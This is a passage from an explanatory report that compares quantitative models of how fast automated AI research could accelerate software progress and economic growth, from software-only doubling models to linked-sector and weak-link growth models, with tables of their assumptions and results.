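The fourth input, p, matters less. It sets how much extra research labour immediately speeds up progress. When p is 0.3, doubling the labour makes progress about 23% faster.

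### One run at the median inputs

The model calculates the length of each doubling of software from the one before:

next doubling = last doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

With all four inputs at their medians, the run goes as follows.

1. Before ASARA, software doubles every three months. Davidson and Houlden count any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as having twice as many copies of the AI.
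2. ASARA makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days.
3. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the second doubling takes about 97% as long as the first.
4. Software has supplied half of recent AI progress, so a year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. The limit is 11 years away, which makes 88 doublings.
5. After about 15 doublings, just under five months in, r has fallen to 1. A doubling now takes between eight and nine days, and from here on they get longer.
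6. By the end of the first year, software has doubled about 35 times. That is 4.4 years of overall progress.

The acceleration contributes little to the result. Even if every doubling had taken 11 days, the initial speed-up would have produced 32 of them in the year. Software also remains well short of its limit, with only 56 of the 88 doublings completed after six years.

The figure of 88 involves some interpretation. A footnote in the paper converts years of progress into doublings at a rate of four a year, which puts the limit 44 doublings of effective compute away. Davidson and Houlden treat a doubling of training efficiency as worth two doublings of software, which gives 88. If the footnote's four doublings a year were software doublings, even the most distant limit would leave room for only eight years of overall progress, and the model could never produce the ten-year results the paper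 reports. The table shows how much this choice matters.

| Overall progress | Software doublings | Time taken, limit at 88 doublings | Time taken, limit at 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 2 years | 16 | 5.0 months | 5.5 months |
| 3 years | 24 | 7.3 months | 10 months |
| 4 years | 32 | 10 months | 29 months |
| 5 years | 40 | 15 months | over 100 years |

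In this run the whole speed-up arrives on the first day. Davidson and Houlden also try a version that starts from today's AI and phases the speed-up in over five years, beginning with a 10% boost. Software is less advanced at that starting point, so they raise the median r to 1.7 and the median distance to 14 years.

A rough calculation with these medians gives about 10 doublings in the first year and about 60 in the next ten months, before the speed-up reaches half its full size. This burst probably comes too early, because the equations as printed let research labour grow in proportion to software from the start, when people would still be doing much of the research.

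### The headline probabilities

Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation that drew all four inputs from the ranges in the first table. They advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

| Overall progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Most runs that fit three years of progress into one year also fit it into four months. The median run is therefore a poor guide to a fast explosion, because the speed-up alone varies by a factor of 16.

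When the speed-up arrives gradually, the chance of three years' progress in one year is nearly the same, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to the more favourable values of r and the limit. The early feedback in the equations may also contribute.

They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been, and possibly more than 10 times, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. The last conclusion follows directly from the input that the limit is at most 16 years of progress away, since no run can then contain 30 years of progress.

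The model holds hardware fixed, so its results leave out any progress from new chips. But it also assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past. That could be too optimistic if developers have to use a lot of compute to generate good training data.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how soon the pace would rise tenfold when λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, in which case each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Both values are averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

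1. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes log₂(10)/(λ − β), or about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to 9.
2. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software doubles the efficiency of training.
3. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The first four doublings take more than 12 of the 17 months, and the last five take less than five months combined. Six or seven weeks later, the equation's solution becomes infinite.

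Chan and colleagues say they ignore limits on compute and data for simplicity, and that their result holds only if r stays at its historical level and nothing else slows progress. Leaving out compute is a serious omission, because Ho and Whitfill calculate that a fixed supply of compute for experiments could cut the returns to research by a factor of three, which would put all their estimates of those returns below 1.

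However, one assumption lengthens the estimate. The calculation uses today's pace of 4.5 months, so it leaves out the sudden increase in research labour when AI takes over. With Davidson and Houlden's eightfold speed-up, the 17 months would shrink to about two.

But their model also accelerates much less. At its median inputs, with r held at 1.2, a tenfold rise in the pace would take about 66 doublings instead of 8.5. The main reason is that doubling research labour raises the pace by 23% in their model and by 164% in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Davidson and Houlden's value is more plausible, since doubling the AI workforce would halve the experiment compute per researcher.

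### Why neither result is a takeoff duration

Davidson and Houlden count years of progress at the old pace, while Chan and colleagues calculate when progress reaches a certain speed. Neither calculation has superintelligence as an end milestone, so neither gives the time to reach it. Turning either result into a takeoff duration requires knowing how much progress separates automated AI research from superintelligence.

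Davidson and Houlden make a rough attempt at this to compare their model with AI 2027. They assume that the median researcher at a leading AI company ranks about 1,000th in the world. AI 2027's superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above that median, which they treat as a further millionfold step up the rankings. ASARA starts about a hundredfold below the best human, so the whole distance from ASARA to the superintelligent researcher is a factor of 100 million. Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE, guesses that a step of this size takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute, or six years of recent progress.

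Superintelligence in every other field might take another four years of progress, for a total of ten. On that assumption, AI 2027 fits ten years of progress into its 13 months, and Davidson and Houlden put the chance of an even faster explosion at around 20%. Their model would also give about an 18% chance of going from ASARA to superintelligence within a year through software alone. If only six years of progress were needed, the chance would be between 18% and 57%. The result depends heavily on two guesses, made outside the simulation, about how ability grows with effective compute.

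The nine doublings in those 17 months multiply training efficiency by 512, or 2.7 OOMs. By the same conversion, that is less than three years of progress and under half the distance to a superintelligent AI researcher. Under Chan and colleagues' equation, the rest would take about six more weeks, but that requires running the equation almost to its singularity.

### Whether efficiency can stand in for intelligence

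Both models treat better software as if it were a larger workforce. Ord objects that this describes a "labour explosion", and Ho and Whitfill argue more bluntly that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably make little difference to the world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a similar argument about people. If research effort is a single quantity, some number of first-year computer science students must be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and names Davidson and Houlden's model among those that ignore the distinction between efficiency and capability.

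They defend the model by counting a gain in ability as one doubling if it speeds up research as much as twice as many copies would, so progress doesn't have to consist only of extra copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the workforce, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The model uses 2, and they describe the conversion as speculative.

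They also estimate r counting only improvements that make AI cheaper to run. They get a value between 1 and 2, so they still think acceleration is fairly likely. Forethought's earlier paper argues that efficiency matters less to software progress than new abilities do. Most of AI's recent economic value has come from new abilities, and developers have generally been more excited about more capable models than cheaper ones.

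This answers the objection that the models ignore intelligence, but it doesn't make the conversion reliable. If no number of students could replace Radford, then no number of copies is equivalent to a large enough gain in ability, and the exchange rate of 2 is meaningless for such gains. Correcting this could speed up or slow the explosion. Ho and Whitfill note that smarter researchers might be worth far more than the models allow, which would raise r. But if the models measured progress by intelligence, which has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, r would be lower.

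The existing estimates of r for AI research measure how efficiently developers train AI, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently its AI runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether the returns to the two kinds of efficiency are similar, and they call it frustrating that there is no good way to combine efficiency and ability in one measure.

Tadepalli's own model separates the two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Efficiency gains alone eventually stall because people still have to do the remaining tasks. Capability gains alone stall as well, because they spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks. Sustained acceleration therefore needs returns above 1 on both:

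efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research labour

capability returns = shrinkage of the human-only share of tasks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research labour)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at GATE's value of 0.61. He estimates how quickly the human-only share shrinks by using the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests, counting only the growth due to better software.

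| Returns | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Accounting for the objection lowers the share of accelerating runs only from 56% to 49%. Unexpectedly, efficiency has the lower returns of the two kinds of progress in 80% of the simulations, so a shortage of AI researchers is a likelier obstacle than AI that can't do enough of the work.

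Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. His model has no term for experiment compute, and it never reaches full automation, where the other two calculations start. It also keeps part of the assumption he criticises, because many poor attempts at a task can still substitute for one excellent attempt. An AI with far better research taste than any human counts only as more efficient, so the model leaves out the main source of acceleration in the AI Futures Model.

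The most useful missing figure is how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether Tadepalli's model produces an intelligence explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

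## A growth model with linked research sectors: a singularity in about six years

Better AI software can speed up chip research, and the income from automation can pay for more chips. The software-only models leave out both effects. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, includes them in a model of the whole economy. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, the equations reach infinity within six years.

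### How the sectors feed one another

AI can do some share of the tasks in four kinds of work:

1. Producing goods and services.
2. Software research, which makes AI more efficient.
3. Hardware research, which gets more computation from each dollar spent on chips.
4. General research, which raises productivity in the rest of the economy.

Progress in one kind of research provides more AI labour for every kind. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers, and some of those workers can design better chips. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, AI raises output and part of the extra output buys more computing power.

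Most economic estimates of AI's effects have no such loops. The notes to the podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?* (Phillips and Korinek, 2026) discuss a well-known estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. Acemoglu multiplied the share of jobs AI is likely to affect by the fraction of their tasks it could do and by the productivity gain per task. Korinek, who developed the growth model with three others, considers this a reasonable description of the AI of 2024 but objects that it ignores later progress and AI's effect on its own development.

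### The condition for explosive growth

Growth is "explosive" in this model if the growth rate itself keeps rising. (In the discussion of GATE, the word meant growth above 30% a year.) Growth is explosive if:

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over: fY in production, fS in software research, fH in hardware research and fA in general research. Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in that kind of research. In the terms used so far, 1/β is the returns to research effort, r. Capital's share of income is α, so labour's share is 1 − α.

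A simplified derivation shows where the terms come from. AI labour is proportional to the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending on chips. The derivation assumes that this spending is a fixed share of output and that the number of human workers is constant, then considers what happens when AI labour doubles.

1. If AI does a share fS of software research, total effort in software research doubles fS times. For example, if fS is 0.5, effort rises by half a doubling, or about 41%.
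2. Each doubling of effort supports 1/βS doublings of software efficiency, so software doubles fS/βS times. By the same reasoning, computation per dollar doubles fH/βH times.
3. Automated production makes output double fY times, once the stock of ordinary capital has grown in step with output.
4. General technology doubles fA/βA times. Each of those doublings is worth 1/(1 − α) doublings of output, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital.
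5. Software, hardware and output all add to AI labour, so the sum of these terms is the number of further doublings that the first one produces.

If the sum is above 1, each round of growth produces a larger one. Forethought's rule of adding the r values of linked loops is the special case in which AI does all the work. Forethought based its note on then-forthcoming mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of this paper's co-authors.

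### Four ways to reach the threshold

The values of β are about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for a general audience by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, lists the sources as a 2020 study of research productivity by Bloom and colleagues and a 2024 study of algorithmic progress in language models by Ho and colleagues.

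The table gives the sum for four cases and for the six-year simulation. The sums are calculated with labour receiving 60% of income, a figure that affects only the general research column. Raising it to two-thirds would change no sum by more than 0.01.

| What AI automates | Production | Software research | Hardware research | General research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research, nothing else | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
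| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 17% of software and hardware research | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 13% of everything | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Simulation: all software research, 5% of everything else | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

The 13% case falls just short because of rounding, and the exact threshold is about 13.3%.

Automating software research alone gives a sum of exactly 1. With a fixed stock of chips, software would then improve at a constant percentage rate. If human engineers kept improving the chips, software would grow faster than exponentially but still without a singularity, meaning it would never reach infinity in finite time. Ord thinks modellers have neglected this kind of growth. Output would grow no faster than before, because in this case AI does nothing outside software research.

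The effect of automation rises steeply near the threshold. In the simplified version, if the human workforce grows at the same rate in every sector, automating 4% of all tasks multiplies long-run economic growth by about 1.4, automating 8% by 2.3 and automating 12% by almost 9. The result for 8% is close to the column's figure, which is that automating 8% doubles growth. An economy could therefore be more than halfway to the threshold and show only a modest acceleration.

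### Why hardware research counts most

Automating 1% of hardware research adds 0.05 to the sum, five times as much as automating 1% of production or software research. The column gives the advantage over production as about ten times, but it is five times when β is 0.2.

The reason is the history of chips, whose transistor counts doubled about every two years for decades (Moore's law). According to Phillips and Korinek, keeping this up required about 8% more chip researchers each year. Doubling every two years is continuous growth of about 35% a year, and dividing 35 by 8 gives an r of about 4.3. That is a β of 0.23, close to the model's 0.2. In general research, by contrast, effort has to double about three times for productivity to double once.

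But the historical figure may not apply in the future. Forethought also starts from an r of about 5 for chip technology. It lowers this to 3 by counting only human thinking, which it assumes is 60% of the inputs to hardware research. Better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, which might double the figure to 6. Forethought then reduces it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and says a further reduction is reasonable because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. It estimates a roughly 65% chance that AI-designed chips alone would sustain accelerating progress.

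The conclusion that automation can be explosive holds even if r for hardware is much lower than 5, but the threshold for automating all sectors equally rises. It is 13% when r is 5, about 18% when r is 3, and about 28% when r is 1.

### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues calibrate the simulation to trends in AI progress, two of which their column cites. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Together, these trends increase effective compute almost tenfold each year. But much of the growth in computing power comes from a sharp rise in investment, which can't keep growing faster than the economy indefinitely.

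The equations show how the acceleration starts. With software research fully automated and βS equal to 1:

growth rate of software = k × (software efficiency × physical compute) / software efficiency = k × physical compute

where k is a constant. Software efficiency cancels out, so the growth rate of software rises only as fast as the supply of physical compute. If chips improve at the pace of Moore's law and spending is flat, software's growth rate goes up by about 40% in a year (from 50% to 70%, say).

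The other loops are weak at first. With 5% of hardware research automated, each doubling of AI labour raises the effort in chip research by only 3.5%. The effect becomes large only once AI labour doubles dozens of times a year instead of a few, so the explosive growth comes late. In a single equation that reaches infinity after six years, the growth rate is twice its initial value after three years, six times after five, and 72 times with one month to go.

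How long the process takes depends on the growth rate at the start and on how far the sum exceeds 1. For a single loop with a β of 1:

years to singularity = 1 / ((sum − 1) × initial growth rate)

With a sum of 1.33 and an initial growth rate of 0.5 (about 65% a year with continuous compounding), output reaches infinity in six years. This takes 40 years if the sum is 1.05, and about 100 years if the sum is 1.33 but growth starts at 3% a year, as in the world economy. The simulation should be less sensitive than this, because human engineers keep adding to the supply of compute even when the loops are weak. Still, Davidson and colleagues also say in their column that output may take many decades to reach infinity when the sum is close to the threshold.

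The returns to software research are the more serious uncertainty. The other three terms in the simulation add up to 0.33, so growth is explosive only if r for software is above about 0.67. Davidson and Houlden's range for r and Tadepalli's 95% interval for efficiency returns both extend below 0.5, which is too low for the six-year singularity. Ho and Whitfill think a shortage of experiment compute could cut the returns by a factor of three, which would lower r from 1 to 0.33 and the sum to 0.66, below the 1 needed for explosive growth.

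### What the six years measure

The six years start from an assumed shock in which AI takes over all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere. The model doesn't estimate when this shock will happen. AI that can do only 5% of the tasks in most of the economy is far from AGI.

The end point is the date at which the equations give infinite output. It isn't a date for superintelligence, because the model has no way to represent AI that is smarter than people. In Ord's terms, the model describes a labour explosion. Superintelligence might arrive well before the singularity if AI also became more intelligent, or never arrive if progress stopped first.

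The combination of 100% and 5% also seems unlikely to last six years. AI that can do everything a software researcher does could probably learn many other jobs, which would raise the 5% and bring the singularity closer.

### Bottlenecks and the speed of automation

The condition and the simulation both assume that AI labour on automated tasks can always make up for a shortage of human labour on the rest. (Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.) With 5% of tasks automated, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises output by about 40%, a millionfold increase doubles it, and output has no maximum.

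With the elasticity of 0.67 used in Davidson's 2023 report, automating 5% of tasks can raise output by at most 17%, however many AI workers there are. As AI labour becomes abundant, each additional AI worker adds less, and the feedback weakens. In growth models where such bottlenecks dominate, the acceleration is spread over decades.

The six-year result depends on the sectors where bottlenecks would bind first. Fully automated software research has no human tasks left to slow it, but it contributes exactly 1.00 to the sum. The remaining 0.33, which lifts the economy over the threshold, comes entirely from sectors where people still do 95% of the tasks.

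Davidson and colleagues answer that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Each newly automated task gives the growing supply of AI workers more useful work and leaves fewer tasks that need people. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, so it doesn't test this answer.

A formula in Tadepalli's paper gives an idea of the speed required. If people are the only ones who can do a share h of research tasks, then even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed:

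human research labour × h^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With σ at 0.61, h has to fall by about 24% for this ceiling to double. Starting from 5% automation, AI would have to do about 28% of tasks after the first doubling of the ceiling, 45% after the second and 58% after the third. The percentage of tasks automated needn't grow any faster than that, but the human share has to keep shrinking for as long as growth accelerates.

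Davidson and colleagues derive the pace of automation needed for an explosion, and their column presents the result as "a statement about possibility". The factors it says will decide whether and how fast an explosion happens include how quickly AI can take over new tasks, which tasks continue to need humans, and physical limits on building computing power. GATE's steep costs for expanding the chip supply quickly are an example of such limits.

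Tadepalli's capability returns measure the pace from data and are probably high enough, but they cover only AI research. The estimate relies on METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months, and on an assumption about how common very long tasks are. METR's tasks come from software and research, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly AI could take over the work of chip engineers, laboratory scientists or builders. Chip research is the largest gap in the evidence, because it accounts for 0.25 of the 0.33 that the six-year singularity depends on.

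## Weak-link growth models: acceleration over decades

Another group of economists rejects the six-year simulation's assumption that AI labour can always make up for a shortage of people. In their models every task is essential, so output depends mostly on the tasks that improve most slowly, which they call weak links. These models project economic output over time and have no milestone for AGI or superintelligence, so a slow result doesn't by itself mean that AI improves slowly.

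### When automation leads to a singularity

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), worked out the conditions under which automation makes growth explode. The answer depends mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

- If σ is above 1, machines can stand in for people entirely, and growth can explode without any further automation.
- If σ is exactly 1, automating a large enough part of production and research is sufficient, as in the model with linked research sectors.
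- If σ is below 1, automating a fixed fraction of tasks is never sufficient, because the tasks left to people limit everything else.

Aghion and colleagues consider the last case the natural one. It fits what economists call Baumol's cost disease. When farming and manufacturing became much more productive, their products became cheap and their share of the economy shrank. Spending moved to services that were harder to improve, and those services came to determine overall growth.

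In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The share of tasks that people do falls towards zero, yet growth settles at about 2% and workers still receive about two thirds of all income. Near-complete automation is therefore compatible with ordinary growth if it happens gradually enough.

### The value of infinite productivity

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, estimates that infinite software would make the United States 2% richer, the same as software's approximate share of the economy.

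That figure corresponds to a σ of 0.5, where the economy works like a relay team whose total time is the sum of its runners' times. A task's share of spending is equivalent to a runner's share of the total time. If a runner who accounts for 2% of the time becomes infinitely fast, the race takes 98% as long, so the team's speed rises by about 2% (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02). This is Amdahl's law, which critics also used against AI 2027.

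Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of spending become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies it to three shares. The three values of σ come from the current version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, an earlier version, and GATE.

| Share of spending that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
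|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.03 times |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | over 100 times |

The one-third figure comes from Jones and Tonetti's assumption that half of all pay goes to cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. (They report a gain of 18% for σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 19%.) The choice of σ matters a great deal for the larger shares, but the gain for software is small at any σ.

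These calculations probably understate the gains, because they assume that people whose work AI takes over do nothing else. If all of them moved to the remaining tasks, the gain from automating cognitive work at σ = 0.3 could be as high as 78%, though this would still be a one-off increase rather than explosive growth.

### Weak links in the American economy since 1950

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on a study of past automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each of several industries and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. For American private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

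They combine these shares with official data on output, capital and labour. Productivity growth, meaning growth that more capital and more workers don't explain, then has two parts:

productivity growth = improvement in people and everything else + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

From 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2% a year. Capital received 35% of income, and machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Multiplying capital's share by this gap gives about 1.3 percentage points a year, slightly more than the total productivity growth.

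Jones and Tonetti then estimate what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. Machines would still have become better at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. On this account, growth came mainly from using fast-improving machines for more and more tasks.

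Jones and Tonetti take their value of 0.3 for σ from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which give estimates between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper bounds, since firms can also replace labour by automating new tasks, which σ doesn't include. They also point out that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, despite an enormous increase in computing power. If σ were above 1, that increase should have raised the share.

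The estimates of past automation are much weaker. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on machines' advantage over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti call the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

### Simulated growth

The forecasting model represents this history as a feedback loop. A fixed share of output pays for research, which improves machines. Firms then use machines for more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. In this model, ideas get harder to find at almost the same rate as in the linked-sector model for general research, and both rates come from the study by Bloom and colleagues.

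Jones and Tonetti run the model from 2020 under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the slower case, machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business. In the faster case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people grew by 9.5 points a year.

| Version of the model | Annual growth | Income per person |
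|---|---|---|
| Business-wide pace, January 2026 | 1.4% at the start | 4% above trend in 2040, 19% above in 2060 |
| Business-wide pace, March 2026 | 2.0% at the start, 2.5% in 2075 | 13% above trend in 2060 |
| Computer-industry pace, March 2026 | 4.2% at the start, over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Growth accelerates from the start in all of these runs, but at the business-wide pace the acceleration would be hard to notice within a lifetime. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, summarises the January results as a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100.

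Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to roughly the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines can take over every task by some date, growth explodes. In a middle case, the share left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. At the business-wide pace, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so it would be almost impossible to tell from economic data which one the world was on.

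The long-run result is also sensitive to the model's parameters. In the January version, growth in the middle case eventually explodes. In the March version, σ is lower and machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people instead of 5, so growth slowly approaches a constant 19% a year. The forecasts for 2060 are nearly the same in both versions.

At the computer-industry pace, the simulation takes about 40 years to reach infinite income. Its calendar dates are less useful, because it already has growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual American rate. The 40-year figure also has no probability distribution. Jones and Tonetti describe their two speeds as extremes and expect the truth to be a mixture.

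A rough formula in their appendix helps explain why this takes so much longer than the six years in the linked-sector simulation. It is the linked-sector formula for the years to singularity, with the sum replaced by Φ, which measures the strength of the feedback. At the computer-industry pace, Φ is 2.06, well above the other model's 1.33. But the initial growth rate is only 4.2% a year, compared with about 65% in the six-year example, so the formula gives 23 years. The full simulation takes longer still. Much of the difference therefore arises because this model starts from the growth rate of the whole economy, while the other starts from that of AI software.

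Jones's slides from May 2026 show even faster growth in the computer-industry case, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere". Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates the 13% growth in that scenario to 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Jones sums up his own view as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

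### Superintelligence with modest growth

AI could become superintelligent in these models while output grows at an ordinary rate. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves itself until its ability at cognitive tasks is infinite. If physical tasks are still essential, the direct effect on output may be modest. Going by the table above, the gain would be 19% at σ = 0.3, which would add less than two percentage points to annual growth if spread over ten years. As a precedent, Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War and economic growth has not accelerated.

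An indirect effect could be far larger, though. A superintelligence could invent better robots, factories and materials, and if nothing limited those inventions, output would explode soon after intelligence did. Aghion and colleagues doubt that progress would be unlimited, because natural laws constrain some processes. For example, thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power stations, however intelligent their designers are.

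Modest growth therefore seems most plausible in the first years after superintelligence arrives, while people and machines are still building the equipment it has designed. Decades of modest growth seem less plausible, because today's physical technology is far from most natural limits. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the growth rate might rise by no more than a tenth of a percentage point during the whole takeoff described in AI 2027.

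AI could be dangerous even if growth is slow. Jones warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring forward its harms, because damaging a single link can have severe consequences. Someone could use an AI with superhuman software skills to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had transformed the economy.

### Weak links inside AI research

Aghion and colleagues apply the same logic to research, dividing the production of ideas into tasks and again setting σ below 1. A one-time increase in the share of tasks that machines can do boosts research but doesn't change its long-run growth rate, because human researchers remain the scarce input. If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer of them, and growth is permanently higher.

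The ceiling on research output in Tadepalli's paper implies a minimum level of automation for the research speed-ups in the AI 2027 forecast. With σ at 0.3, AI has to do at least 68% of research tasks to make research 5 times as fast, about 90% to make it 25 times as fast, and about 98% to make it 250 times as fast.

But AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher does the whole job, so AI research has no human weak link, though compute for experiments may still be one. Jones and Tonetti's model can't represent this. It funds research out of general output, so a single automation process covers both research and everything else. In the model, a shortage of electricians or kindergarten teachers therefore holds back the invention of better machines. This is reasonable for drug trials or chip factories, but much less so for AI systems that write and test software.

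In the January version of the paper, a one-time 25% increase in research productivity raises the gain in income by 2040 from 4% to 22%. Automated AI research could raise research productivity by much more, at least in fields where thinking is the main constraint. The slow near-term results therefore depend on research continuing to improve at roughly its historical pace.

### Growth after full automation

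The usual reply to weak-link arguments is that human bottlenecks disappear once machines can do every task. Jones and Tonetti agree, and growth in their model explodes when the last weak links are gone. They cite Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) among the papers that raise the possibility that automating both production and research would lead to explosive growth.

Aghion and colleagues give a simple version in which the date of full automation is an input. From that date, output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines and other capital and A is its productivity. If a share i of output goes into investment and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, then:

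growth of output = growth of A + i × A − δ

Suppose a year's output is 40% of the capital stock on the day of full automation, investment is 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out annually, as at the start of Jones and Tonetti's simulations. The last two terms then add 3 percentage points to growth. If A improves by 2% a year, total growth is 5% at first and takes about 71 years to reach 30%. If A improves by 10% a year, close to the pace in the computer industry, growth is 13% at first and passes 30% after about 11 years. Growth would rise sooner if AI also accelerated research. Aghion and colleagues show that fully automated research can produce a true singularity if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

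Full automation removes the limits that come from human labour, but machines can also have weak links. If some essential process stopped improving and held A at 0.4, the economy in this example would grow by only 3% a year. Investing half of its output instead of a fifth in more machines of the same kind would raise growth to 15%.

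## Start and end points: whether the models time the same interval

Jones and Tonetti's 40-year interval is almost 40 times as long as the 13 months in the AI 2027 forecast, but the two intervals start and end at different points. The table lists each model's start and end points.

| Model | Start | End | Duration and spread | Definition of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's compute-centric model | AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of cognitive tasks | 3 years (10th to 90th percentile: 0.3 to 20) | In words only, outside the simulation |
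| GATE | 2025, with AI able to do about 10% of all tasks | AI can do every task, including physical ones | Roughly 10 years, no spread | None |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | Superhuman coder | Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 13 months (80% interval: 3 months to over 70 years) | Yes |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's parameters | Automated Coder | ASI | Median over 3 years (26% under 1 year, 43% under 3) | Yes |
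| Software-only simulation | AI replaces a company's researchers, with 900 times the labour | None | At least 3 years of progress within one year: 57%. At least 10 years: 18% | None |
| Software-only calculation | AI research fully automated, at today's pace | Ten times today's pace | 17 months, no spread | None |
| Linked research sectors | AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks | Infinite output | 6 years, no spread | None |
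| Weak links, computer-industry pace | US economy in 2020 | Infinite income | 40 years, no spread | None |

Only two rows end at superintelligence, and the same group of forecasters produced both. GATE's ten years is approximate, but the AI Futures Project reports that the model's median settings put AGI in 2034, nine years after the simulation begins.

Davidson writes in his Open Philanthropy report that he knows of no very principled way to choose the start and end points. One alternative he considers is the time it takes economic growth to rise from 5% to 30% a year. That is easy to measure, but bottlenecks could delay the growth until long after AI had become far more capable. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson chose an earlier interval because he thought the more important disagreement was over how long AI would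 take to go from economically important to matching people.

### Five kinds of end point
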